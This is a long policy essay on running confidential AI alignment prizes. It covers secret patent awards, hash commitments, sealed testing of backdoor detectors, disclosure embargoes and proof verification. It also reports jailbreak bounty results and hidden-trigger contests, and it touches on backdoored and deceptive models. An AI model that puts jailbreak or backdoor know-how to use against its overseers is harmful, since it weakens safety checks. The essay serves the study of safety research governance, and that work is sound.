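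*For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006) describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi fared under this system. In 1934 Fermi and his colleagues in Rome discovered that slow neutrons were better at setting off nuclear reactions, and patented a way to slow neutrons down. The patent became very valuable during the war because reactors that made material for atomic bombs depended on slow neutrons. Fermi and his co-inventor Emilio Segrè worked on the bomb, so they couldn't explain this to the businessman who managed the patent without breaking security rules. In October 1945 a senior official agreed to pay about $900,000, but the money never came.

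The inventors applied for compensation in 1948. Bennett Boskey, a lawyer for the Atomic Energy Commission, denied that their method was essential to making the bomb. He admitted in a law journal that claimants were "to a considerable extent working in the dark". Claimants couldn't see all the secret evidence available to his office, and they had no right to cross-examine witnesses about other secret methods.

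Boskey also raised a conflict of interest, because Fermi sat on a committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. The Department of Justice agreed, and thought the conflict invalidated the claims of Fermi's co-inventors too. In 1953 the inventors settled for $300,000, about $28,000 each after tax. Secrecy was one reason the sum was low. Another was that one of the inventors, Bruno Pontecorvo, had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, which left the others in a poor position to bargain.

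*Incentives & Awards*, a US government review from about 1976, is more favorable to the board. The board had decided 29 of its 38 cases and published 20 of those decisions. The median case took three years and four months, though one took 18 years. The government paid less than $1 million in total to settle four claims involving billions of dollars' worth of reactors and enriched uranium. The review cites this as a success, though the inventors may have disagreed.

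### The Truman Prize

The Truman Prize of 2022 was designed for work that nobody could credit in public. *The $100,000 Truman Prize* (Spartz, 2022) offered prizes of $5,000 to $10,000 to people in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) who had given up credit to make their work more effective. The $100,000 in the title was the whole fund, which confused some readers.

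Someone who knew about the work would nominate the person who did it. A committee member with relevant knowledge would choose two other people to help check the story, consider any information hazards and decide how much to publish. They could hide the winner, the work or both, but all three had to put their names to the award. An announcement might say only that these three people had given $5,000 for an unspecified project in biosecurity. Readers would know whose judgment they were relying on without knowing how the three had reached it.

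One commenter thought the prize would encourage deception, since an organisation might do something the public would object to and then hide it. Others pointed out that government employees might break the law by accepting the money. Another doubted that anyone would give up credit for $5,000. One commenter joked that he hoped for a reward for the information hazards he had kept to himself, but couldn't prove that he had any. No awards from the prize are publicly known, so we can learn more from it about how to design a confidential award than about how well one works.

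### Confidential testing in AI contests

AI companies already run confidential bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find and report flaws in their models. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5, meaning a single prompt that would make the model answer all ten test questions about dangerous biology and chemistry. Entrants had to apply for access and sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found.

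Anthropic ran an invitation-only bounty in 2024, with rewards of up to $15,000, to test classifiers that screened a model's inputs and outputs. It reported that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 it opened a revised version to the public for about a week. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The revised version refused fewer harmless requests, so this isn't a fair comparison of private and public testing, but the results suggest that a sponsor shouldn't rely too heavily on an invited group's failure to break a defence.

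A company that runs a bounty judges attacks on its own product. If it is slow to fix a flaw, a confidentiality agreement may keep the person who found it from warning anyone. An independent prize sponsor would have less reason to hide a flaw, unless its money came from the company responsible.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which began in 2022, shows how a sponsor can use hidden models. It offered a total of $250,000 for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. The organisers tested entries on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind as well as on public ones, so an entrant couldn't win just by finding a quirk of the public models. They awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000 each and none of the larger prizes. Google researchers then tried the eleven winning tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computing power, and only four of the tasks still showed worse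 performance with size. Testing on hidden models made the results more reliable for models of the sizes tested, but could not show how larger models would perform.

The hidden-trigger contest that Delaney mentions, run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, came closer to judging a result without learning the method. The judge wouldn't need to know whether the entrant found the trigger through a new interpretability tool, weeks of guesswork or a tip from a friend.

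A sponsor that wants to reward a method rather than a lucky guess could ask for the triggers of 20 models trained in different ways. But most alignment results don't produce an answer that a judge can test by typing it into a model. If a team claims that its training makes a model honest even when nobody is checking, someone has to examine the training and the model.

### A confidential procedure

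Suppose a team has invented a detector for backdoored models and wants to enter it for the prize without making it public. The sponsor could handle the entry in five steps.

**Registering the entry.** The team first needs to prove that it had the detector by a certain date. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, did this on paper. Wellerstein's *Atomic Patents* reports that the project's patent division recorded more than 5,600 inventions and prepared some 2,100 patent applications, which it filed in secret. The team can use a cryptographic hash to get a similar record without showing its work to an official.

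A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that give the same one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the word "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. The team sends the sponsor the hash of its entry, and the sponsor publishes it with the date. When the judges receive the entry, they calculate its hash and check that it matches the published one.

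A short or predictable entry needs more protection. If the team's secret is which of a model's 60 layers the detector reads, a rival could hash "layer 1", "layer 2" and so on until one matched. The team can prevent this by hashing "layer 17" together with a salt, which is a long random number. A salt of 256 random bits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so the rival can't try them all. The team keeps the salt private until it hands over the entry.

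This dated commitment proves only that the entry existed by that date and hasn't changed since. A team could register a thousand versions and later reveal the one that worked, so the rules should allow only one commitment per team. The file should also include the team's name, or a rival could copy the hash and claim the entry as its own. The sponsor, too, should publish hashes of its test models and scoring rules before it sees any entries, so that entrants can later check that the judges didn't change the test to suit a favourite.

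The sponsor publishes the judges' names, employers and financial interests. One group of judges sets the tests and sees only the scores, while a smaller group reads the method. Most of the judges therefore don't know how the detector works and can't reveal it.

**Testing in a sealed environment.** The sponsor's staff run the detector on computers with no outside connection, using models the competing team has never seen, and release only the score. This protects the detector from outsiders and the test models from a submitted program that might copy them. If the sponsor has to borrow realistic models from a frontier developer, that developer shouldn't be allowed to compete.

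As an invented example, the test could use 20 pairs of models, each with one normal model and one backdoored model, and require the detector to pick out the backdoored one in at least 18 pairs. The chance of doing this by guessing is

(190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 1 in 5,000

If 100 teams entered detectors that only guessed, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 2%. The sponsor can make that chance much smaller by testing any successful entry again on new pairs.

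An independent team can try to reproduce the result on other models, using the code and a written description but no help from the inventors. The team will probably need more than these. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Code was available for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. A prize's rules should require these as well. The team can also try to break a winning method, and estimate its capability spillover by training models with and without it.

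The public statement of the judges' findings should describe the test and its limits precisely enough that people won't mistake the winning entry for a general solution. For example, it could report that a detector registered on 10 January identified 19 of 20 backdoored models, that a second team identified 17 of 20 in a new set, and that nobody tested the detector on models trained to evade it. It should also give the false alarm rate and the number of attempts allowed.

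Rivals learn from even a careful statement that the problem can be solved. If the statement also names the general approach, they may reinvent the method, as MindsAI's rivals did in the ARC Prize. The statement should therefore describe only what the detector did.

### What zero-knowledge proofs could add

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that a red ball and a green ball are different colours. Ben puts them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. Ben ends up convinced that the colours differ, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

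In principle, a team could use such a proof to show that its registered program got a particular score on a test, without showing anyone the program. The judges would then have no method to leak. However, the team would ordinarily need the test models to produce the proof, so the models would no longer be hidden from it. The sponsor could instead produce the proof itself after a sealed test, showing the public that the announced score came from the registered program and the test models the sponsor had committed to, without revealing either. This would make it much harder to invent a score, although the sponsor would still know the method.

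Producing a zero-knowledge proof about a program takes far more computing power than running the program. It may be practical for a small detector, but proving that someone trained a large model in a particular way would take much more computation. Delaney suggests that a prize could fund zero-knowledge proofs about what computers are being used for, and better tools of that kind might eventually help to judge prizes too.

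A proof also can't show that the statement was worth proving. In a hidden-trigger contest, an entrant could prove that they knew an input that made the model misbehave, but that input might be an ordinary jailbreak rather than the hidden trigger. Someone would have to look at the input to tell the difference. Judges who see only a proof can't tell whether the method would help attackers or make models more capable, and those risks are among the main reasons for keeping it confidential.

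### Judges who work for frontier developers

Many of the people best able to judge an alignment method work for frontier developers. A judge who learns from a submission that an unusual training signal works could steer her own team towards it without copying any code. A confidentiality agreement would offer limited protection, because it would be hard to prove where her team got the idea.

The simplest remedy is to keep current employees of these companies out of the group that reads the method. They could still suggest tests and try to fool the detector without reading it. Academics and former employees could read the method if they promised not to work for a frontier developer for a year or so, and the sponsor would have to pay them for that. Delaney recommends independent judges for any prize that AI company employees fund, mainly to protect the prize's reputation.

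These rules would leave fewer eligible experts, and they might miss a flaw that a developer's engineer would notice. If the sponsor can't find enough independent judges, it could admit engineers from several rival companies so that no single company gains an advantage. But then more people would know the method, and several frontier developers could use it.

### Leaks

Daniel P. Gross studied about 11,200 US patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. He found that the orders kept the technology out of the public domain but also seem to have reduced and delayed later inventions that built on it. A prize sponsor would have less power to enforce secrecy than a wartime government, since it could sue someone for breaking a contract but couldn't imprison them.

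The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the method. In the table below, each person has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in any year. The 1% figure is invented, and a hacker could also steal the method through no fault of theirs.

| People who know the method | Chance of a leak within one year | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 30 | 26% | 45% |
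| 100 | 63% | 87% |

A sponsor can therefore expect ten people to keep a secret for a year, but shouldn't count on a hundred people keeping one for two years. It could let judges read the method only on a few computers in one building, give each reader a slightly different copy to trace leaks, and judge quickly. It should also decide in advance what to publish if the method leaks, because defenders would then need the details as soon as attackers had them.

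### Favouritism and appeals

A secret panel could favour friends, or a sponsor could refuse to pay a deserving winner and save a billion dollars. Fermi and Pollen both faced governments that stood to save money by rejecting their claims. A sponsor can remove this incentive by giving the prize money to an independent trustee before the contest opens, under a rule that any unspent money goes to later prizes. The judges' pay shouldn't depend on whether anyone wins.

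Hiding the teams' names from the judges would help a little, although experts often recognise one another's work. An outside auditor with access to everything would be more useful, because the auditor could confirm publicly, without describing the entries, that the judges followed the rules. The sponsor should also decide before the contest whether its own advisers can enter. Fermi learned that his advisory role was a problem only after he had filed his claim.

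Secrecy makes it harder to appeal but doesn't rule it out. According to *Incentives & Awards*, losing parties took seven of the Patent Compensation Board's decisions to court, and the courts upheld four of them. Even an unlikely claimant could get a hearing. In *Cornell Joel Grossman, D.D.S. v. United States of America*, a dentist said he had been the first to give the government the formulas for the hydrogen bomb. The court sent his case back to the Atomic Energy Commission, where the board heard his evidence and ruled against him, and the court then upheld that decision. The U.S. Code still provides for such a board.

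A prize could offer a faster version with a panel of new judges, bound by the same confidentiality rules. The entrant should see all the evidence about its own entry, including the test logs. If the dispute is about a rival's entry, the entrant could choose a representative from a list of vetted experts. The representative would examine the rival's method but not describe it to the entrant. This avoids some of the unfairness that Boskey described. A typical case took the board three years and four months, and a detector could be obsolete by then, so the panel should have to decide within a few months.

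### Losing entrants who publish

A losing team may publish a method much like the winner's, perhaps to show that the judges were wrong. Organizers could discourage this by paying losing teams to keep their work confidential, which would give the teams something to lose by breaking the agreement. Paying $1 million to each of 50 serious losing teams would cost $50 million, only 5% of a billion-dollar prize.

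The confidentiality agreement should have an end date and let teams publish anything they can show was already in print. It should also let them report a serious danger to the authorities, or the sponsor could end up hiding flaws in systems that people are using. Researchers whose careers depend on publishing may still refuse to sign, and some of the best teams might stay away.

The sponsor could reduce the number of people who have to sign by running the sealed tests before asking anyone to explain a method. Teams that failed would not have told the judges how their programs worked, and could publish as they liked. Only the teams that passed would have to accept the payment and keep quiet. The sponsor would lose control over the failed entries, but those are less likely to contain a method worth hiding. The sponsor still can't bind a team that never enters, and that team may publish the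 same method while the judges are testing it.

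## Who should receive a winning result first, and how long should others wait?

A sponsor that wants to delay publishing a winning result should probably give it first to independent testers, then to the developers that can use it, and publish it after about six months. By then, there is a fair chance that somebody else will have found the same method. Companies that let anyone download their models will also have roughly caught up with the systems on which the winner tested it. The most thoroughly tested way to manage such a delay comes from computer security, where researchers designed it for flaws that a company can fix.

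### How software makers get time to fix a flaw

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who privately reports a flaw to the software's maker usually sets a deadline for publishing the details. When it passes, the researcher publishes them even if the maker has done nothing, which keeps the maker from ignoring the report.

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives software makers 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 to install it. The team, which looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, publishes the details on day 77 if the maker releases a patch on day 47. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes then. A maker that needs slightly longer can ask for up to 14 extra days, which moves publication to day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days instead of 90. The two sides can agree to publish sooner, but the policy offers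 no extension beyond 14 days.

In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial in which it publicly announces each report of a flaw within about a week of sending it to the product's maker (Willis, 2025). The announcement gives the maker, the product and the deadline for a fix, but doesn't describe the flaw. The team's *Reporting Transparency* log shows that the trial was still running in November 2026. Apple had until 28 January 2027 to fix several flaws that the team had reported on 30 October 2026. A prize sponsor could publish a similar notice with the date on which an embargo ends, so that everyone without early access knows how long they have to wait.

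### What happened when companies held back models

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, with a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, outside researchers studied how people might misuse it. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next-largest model's. We can't tell from this whether the delay prevented harm or the model was never very dangerous. Two recent graduates published their own replication of the full model three months before OpenAI released it.

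In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Reddit users brought up GPT-2 while debating whether the warnings were hype or marketing, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic had more concrete reasons for caution than OpenAI had with GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

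Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In June, it announced about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it introduced three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. It also loosened the confidentiality agreements its partners had originally requested, to let them share findings and advice with other companies and the public (Tech Brew, *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*).

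Finding flaws soon became easier than fixing them. According to a May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws the company had reported to them. Much of the 90-day period remained, and serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A deadline doesn't help much if recipients are too busy to act, so a prize sponsor should find out how long developers need to test a method before setting the length of an embargo.

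OpenAI restricted only some uses of GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that only a group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities at first. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI plans to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security, once it is confident that the model helps defenders without helping attackers too much. A prize sponsor should name its recipients, as Anthropic named its launch partners, so that outsiders can judge whether it chose them fairly.

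### Why an alignment result is harder to hand out

Coordinated disclosure sends a report of a software flaw first to the company best placed to fix it. If a sponsor followed the same rule with an alignment result, it would often give a head start to the companies most able to speed up the development of more capable systems. The only useful thing a software maker can do with a report about its own product is fix the flaw, but a frontier developer that receives an alignment method may be able to use it to make its models more capable as well as safer. It is likely to be better at this than anyone else, because it has more computing power and knows its own models.

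An alignment result also can't reach users as quickly as a software patch. A developer has to train a model with the method, test it and replace the old model, so the case for a fixed 90-day deadline is weaker than it is for software vulnerabilities.

Controlling access to a model is easier than controlling what people do with an idea. Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor the requests their partners send to their models and withdraw access from anyone who misuses it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* lists identity checks, agreed limits on testing, logs and human oversight among the safeguards, and explains that approved partners don't pass their access on to their customers. But once a sponsor has explained a training method to an engineer, it can't withdraw that knowledge.

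Some parts of an entry resemble ordinary software flaws. If a team discovers a new jailbreak while testing its robust-training method, the sponsor can tell the affected developers at once and publish the jailbreak after 90 days, whatever it decides about the method. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies, arranged for researchers at other companies to be notified, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

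### A disclosure ladder

A sponsor can publish some parts of a result and withhold others, because the parts carry different risks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a disclosure ladder with four levels.

Suppose a team wins a prize for training models to admit when they have cut corners on a programming task. Its entry contains the training code, a grader that spots cut corners, the test results, and a list of tricks that still fool the grader. Other developers could use the grader to train better programming models, but anyone could use the tricks to get bad code past the grader. The table shows what would happen to the entry at each level.

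| Level | What Navaie's ladder releases | The invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where the law allows, the tests, overall results and a summary of what remains uncertain | Everyone gets the training code, the grader and the results |
| L1: public with redactions | The same, without the prompts, model weights or attack details that carry the risk, and with a record of the reasons | Everyone gets the results and most of the code, but not the grader or the tricks |
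| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, to approved outsiders who try to reproduce or break the result | Approved testers get everything and agree not to share it |
| L3: delayed release | The existence of the result and the reason for the delay now, and the material once the risk has fallen | Everyone learns that the method exists, and gets it later |

A sponsor could apply different levels to different parts of a result. It might publish the test results immediately, give the grader and the tricks only to testers, and release the training code after six months. L3 isn't necessarily more secret than L2, despite its higher number, because L2 concerns who gets the material and L3 concerns when they get it. An embargo with named recipients combines the two.

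The ladder separates evidence that a method works from the means of using it. Navaie compares this with the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and side effects but not how they make the drug. However, a developer can't use an unexplained training method the way a patient can take a drug without knowing how it's made. The sponsor could come closer to the drug industry's arrangement by running the grader on its own computers and letting developers submit code for scoring. It could then see who was using the grader and for what. But a developer that collected enough scores could train its own copy of the grader, so the sponsor would have to limit how many scores each developer could request.

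Navaie intends L2 of his ladder for people who check a result, not companies that want to use it, so the ladder helps more with choosing the first recipients than with choosing which developers come next. Independent testers should go first because they have no product to improve and because independent checking is rare. In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is small and only one person classified the papers, but a sponsor can't assume that somebody else has checked a result.

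### How long until somebody else finds the method?

An embargo protects a method only until another team finds it. Suppose other teams together find it at a constant rate of 0.1 a month, so that on average it takes ten months. The chance that at least one of them has found it after *T* months is

1 − e^(−0.1*T*)

This is about 26% at three months and 70% at twelve months. Nobody has measured the rate for alignment results, so the table also shows a slower rate and a faster one.

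| Assumed rate of rediscovery | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 a month | 9% | 16% | 30% |
| 0.1 a month | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| 0.3 a month | 59% | 83% | 97% |

Lengthening an embargo brings diminishing returns. At the middle rate, a six-month embargo keeps the method secret for 4.5 months on average, because another team sometimes finds it early. A twelve-month embargo keeps it secret for 7 months on average. Doubling the embargo therefore adds only 2.5 months of secrecy, but researchers who depend on the sponsor for the method may have to wait six months longer.

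A sponsor can get some idea of the rate from the contest. If three losing entries contain most of the winning method, other people are clearly close to it, and a long embargo would achieve little. If the judges have never seen anything like the winner's approach, the slower rate is more plausible. The replication of GPT-2 after six months is a poor guide because OpenAI had published a paper describing the model, and copying from a description is usually easier than discovering a method from scratch.

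Leaks raise the rate further. If each person who knows the method has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year, 100 people add about 0.08 a month to the rate. The method then has a 67% chance of getting out within six months, compared with 48% if only ten people know it. Several frontier developers could easily involve 100 people, which is another reason to start with a few testers.

A team that rediscovers the method may also keep it secret. A frontier developer that did this could use the method without accepting any of the sponsor's conditions, and the sponsor would continue the embargo without knowing that it restrained only the people who had agreed to it.

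### When open-weight developers will need it

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months on average between January and late May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the most capable open-weight model and looked for the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. The lag grew to six months when they required the open-weight model to have the higher score. They had previously found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

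The true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers aim more directly at the public ones. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's four months, the lag would be nearly eight months.

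The lag measures how soon other developers match a model's general ability by any route. They might rediscover a particular method much sooner or later than that, but the lag gives a rough idea of when they will need it. Suppose a kind of deception appears only in models as capable as today's best, and the winning method prevents it. If the lag is four to eight months, then during the last four to eight months of a twelve-month embargo, open-weight developers would be releasing such models without the method, and they could not recall them afterwards.

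An embargo of four to six months would avoid most of this. At the middle rate in the table, there would also still be a better-than-even chance when it ended that nobody else had found the method. A longer embargo does less harm if the method can be used only on models more capable than any that open-weight developers are likely to build for a year.

### Which companies count as frontier developers?

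A sponsor that promises frontier developers early access has to decide which companies qualify. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading models, so some of them can meet this definition. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, while OpenAI's o3, released a year earlier, scored 147.3. The margins of error overlap, but Moonshot has a reasonable claim to be a frontier developer.

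The Forum's own membership is much narrower. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all American or American-owned. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria also include a record of taking safety seriously. A sponsor that gave a result only to the Forum's members would leave out Moonshot and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The sponsor would do better to publish criteria that any company can try to meet, such as a minimum score on named tests, an outside security check, and acceptance of the conditions.

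Companies abroad are the hardest case. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that copied their models by collecting the outputs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The three companies would probably object if a sponsor gave those competitors a powerful training method at the same time as them. A sponsor might also struggle to enforce a contract in another country. But people everywhere download Chinese open-weight models, so a method that never reaches the developers of those models leaves many users unprotected. Giving a result with a large spillover only to a few American companies could also create the kind of lead that is worth racing for in Gan's model.

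As a compromise, the sponsor could test models that excluded developers send in. The developers would learn whether a model had the fault that the winning method prevents, and could try to fix it in their own way. Testing would reveal less than sharing the method, although developers could still train their models to pass the test.

Competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals, may also cause problems. A small company might argue that the leading developers had helped shut it out of a method its customers expected. If the recipients jointly promised not to use the method to improve their products, that could raise a separate legal question. The Forum reports that it designed its own arrangements to comply with antitrust law. A sponsor could lower the risk by choosing the recipients itself under published criteria, signing a separate contract with each, and ending the embargo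 on a fixed date. It would still need legal advice in every country where the recipients do business.

Independent researchers lose most from a long embargo. A doctoral student may spend a year reinventing a method that frontier developers can already study on their own systems. A sponsor could reserve half the early-access places for outside researchers and pay for their computing. Anthropic provided similar support to cybersecurity defenders when it committed up to $100 million in Mythos Preview credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

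### What the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers

Frontier developers already have a channel for exchanging sensitive safety information. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement that covers three kinds:

- weaknesses in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

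The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum has used it to develop test data on prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses. The Forum also plans to try sharing with frontier companies that aren't members.

A new alignment method doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. If testers found a way to fool the invented grader, members could share that as a weakness. The grader itself is neither a weakness nor a threat, and it would count as a capability of concern only if it could help a model do something very dangerous. A sponsor that wanted to distribute results through the Forum would probably need the members to add a category.

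The agreement also limits how members can use information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including safety research, evaluations, stronger safeguards and the safe development of models. Under safe development, a company can generate training data that fixes known safety gaps. That would be a sensible rule for information about jailbreaks, but it would do little to limit the spillover from an alignment method. A company could train its next model with the grader for safety reasons and also make the model better at programming. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how the Forum would deal with a member that broke the rules.

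### What recipients should promise

A promise to use a method "only for safety" is hard to check, so a sponsor should ask recipients for actions that leave evidence. Each recipient could keep a list of everyone who has read the method and tell an outside auditor about every training run that uses it. It could also test each model's general ability with and without the method and give the auditor the results. Those results would be some of the first direct measurements of capability spillover, and the sponsor could use them to decide how quickly to publish.

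Recipients should also have to test the method during their head start, since a company might otherwise take it to keep up with its rivals and then leave it unused. The sponsor could give each developer two months to try the method on a real model and report whether it worked. A developer that decided not to adopt it would have to explain why. Any recipient that found a flaw should tell the others within a few days, since they might be training models with the same method.

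The Forum warns that companies share less when they fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. The sponsor should therefore promise not to punish a recipient for reporting bad results, and should keep commercially sensitive details from the other companies.

A sponsor could require a deposit from each company and keep it if the company uses the method in forbidden ways or passes it on. But a $50 million deposit would do little to deter a developer that valued exclusive use of a method at $3 billion. The threat of losing access to later results might be a stronger deterrent if the sponsor planned to run several contests.

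### Who can end or extend the embargo?

Project Zero settles most of this in advance, since its deadlines apply to every maker and allow only a short extension. Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves when to widen access to their models. That is reasonable for a company responsible for its own product, but the first recipients of a prize-winning method shouldn't decide how long their rivals wait, because they could always justify a longer delay by proposing another test.

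Navaie proposes a committee with at least three members: the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. To restrict a result, the committee must state who could misuse it and how, the likely harm, whether a partial restriction would be enough, the level of disclosure, and a date or condition for reconsidering. Omitting any of these is a reason to reject the restriction. A public log names the committee's members and the kinds of material they are withholding. Anyone can challenge the decision, which then goes to a new committee with at least half its members drawn from outside the original one.

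A prize sponsor would need to change the lead researcher's role here, because the lead researcher would be the winner and might want to publish early for the recognition or delay publication to sell advice to the recipients. The winner and anyone from a recipient company should be able to give evidence but not vote.

The safest default is to publish on the agreed date unless the committee votes for a delay. The committee could be allowed to extend the embargo once, by three months, if the recipients' tests reveal a danger that nobody knew about at the start. For example, the recipients might find that the method brings capabilities forward by more time than it saves in safety work.

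The committee should also be able to end the embargo early. If somebody else publishes the method, or it leaks, continuing the embargo mainly hurts the people who have kept to it. Project Zero's seven-day rule for flaws already under attack could serve as a model for the timetable. At a rediscovery rate of 0.1 a month, another team would find the method during almost half of six-month embargoes, so the sponsor should have the full publication ready from the first day.

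If the rate of rediscovery is constant, a method that nobody has found after six months still has a 26% chance of being found in the next three, the same as at the start. A three-month extension would then be worth as much as the first three months were. Before granting one, the committee would have to judge whether another developer has already found the method and is using it quietly.

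## Should the prize pay for results that are safe to publish or for results that can be verified?

A large alignment prize should pay for verifiable results, and publication should be a separate decision. A method that works can still be dangerous to publish, and paying for harmless results could reward useless ones. Verification also proves less than it seems to, as mathematicians found in the autumn of 2026 when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers.

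### Four invented entries

Suppose four teams compete for a prize. The first has proved a theorem about debate, the oversight method in which two models argue in front of a judge. One model claims to know the result of a calculation with a million steps, which is too long for the judge to follow. It states the result at the halfway point, and its opponent says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after 20 rounds only one step is left, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. According to the theorem, a model that honestly reports every intermediate result always wins, as long as the judge checks the last step correctly.

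The second team has a detector that reads a model's internal state to tell whether the model has a backdoor. The third claims that its training recipe keeps models honest even when nobody is checking. The fourth has written an account of what every part of a large current model does.

The scores in the table are rough judgments out of five.

| Entry | How to verify it, and who could | What publication would risk | Ease of verification | Risk of publication |
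|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate theorem | A computer checks the proof, and a few mathematicians check what it states | Little, unless developers use debate to train more capable models | 5 | 1 |
| Backdoor detector | Independent testers try it on models the team has never seen | Attackers learn to build backdoors that it misses | 4 | 4 |
| Honesty recipe | A lab trains large models with and without it, then looks for lies over a year or more | Some commercial benefit to developers, little help to attackers | 2 | 2 |
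| Full account of a model | Interpretability researchers use it to predict the effects of changes to the model, and check samples by hand | Attackers learn how safeguards work, and developers may learn to build better models | 1 | 5 |

A sponsor cannot tell how easy an entry will be to verify from its risk alone. The theorem and the recipe are both fairly safe to publish, but a computer can check the theorem in hours, while nobody may ever be sure about the recipe. The recipe's low risk score is based on the assumption that honesty adds little to ability, which fits the finding of Ren and colleagues that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

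Hypothetical entries can't show how often the tests for safety and verifiability would disagree. The tests are also connected in one way, because fewer people will check a risky entry that the sponsor keeps confidential, so it needs stronger evidence from the start.

### What a formal proof leaves out

To check a proof by computer, somebody translates the definitions, the theorem and every step into a programming language such as Lean. Lean accepts the code only if each step follows from earlier ones. It doesn't check whether the code matches the English version, or whether the theorem's assumptions hold in the real world. For example, if real judges get 5% of single steps wrong, a dishonest debater could win by steering the argument towards one of those steps, even though the theorem about debate is still true.

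The translation can fail, as it did with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 the company published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about whether these equations can break down. Mathematicians thought the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

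The written proof came with Lean code, and a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that in at least one place the written proof claims a stronger estimate than the code proves, so the code can't guarantee that the written proof is right. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the written proof's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs.

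The same mismatch could do more damage in an alignment contest, because engineers would probably build an oversight system from the paper even though the computer had checked a weaker protocol.

The code can also match the paper and still not answer the prize question. Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another Millennium Prize problem is to prove that the theory is mathematically sound and predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved the first half in October 2026. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied.

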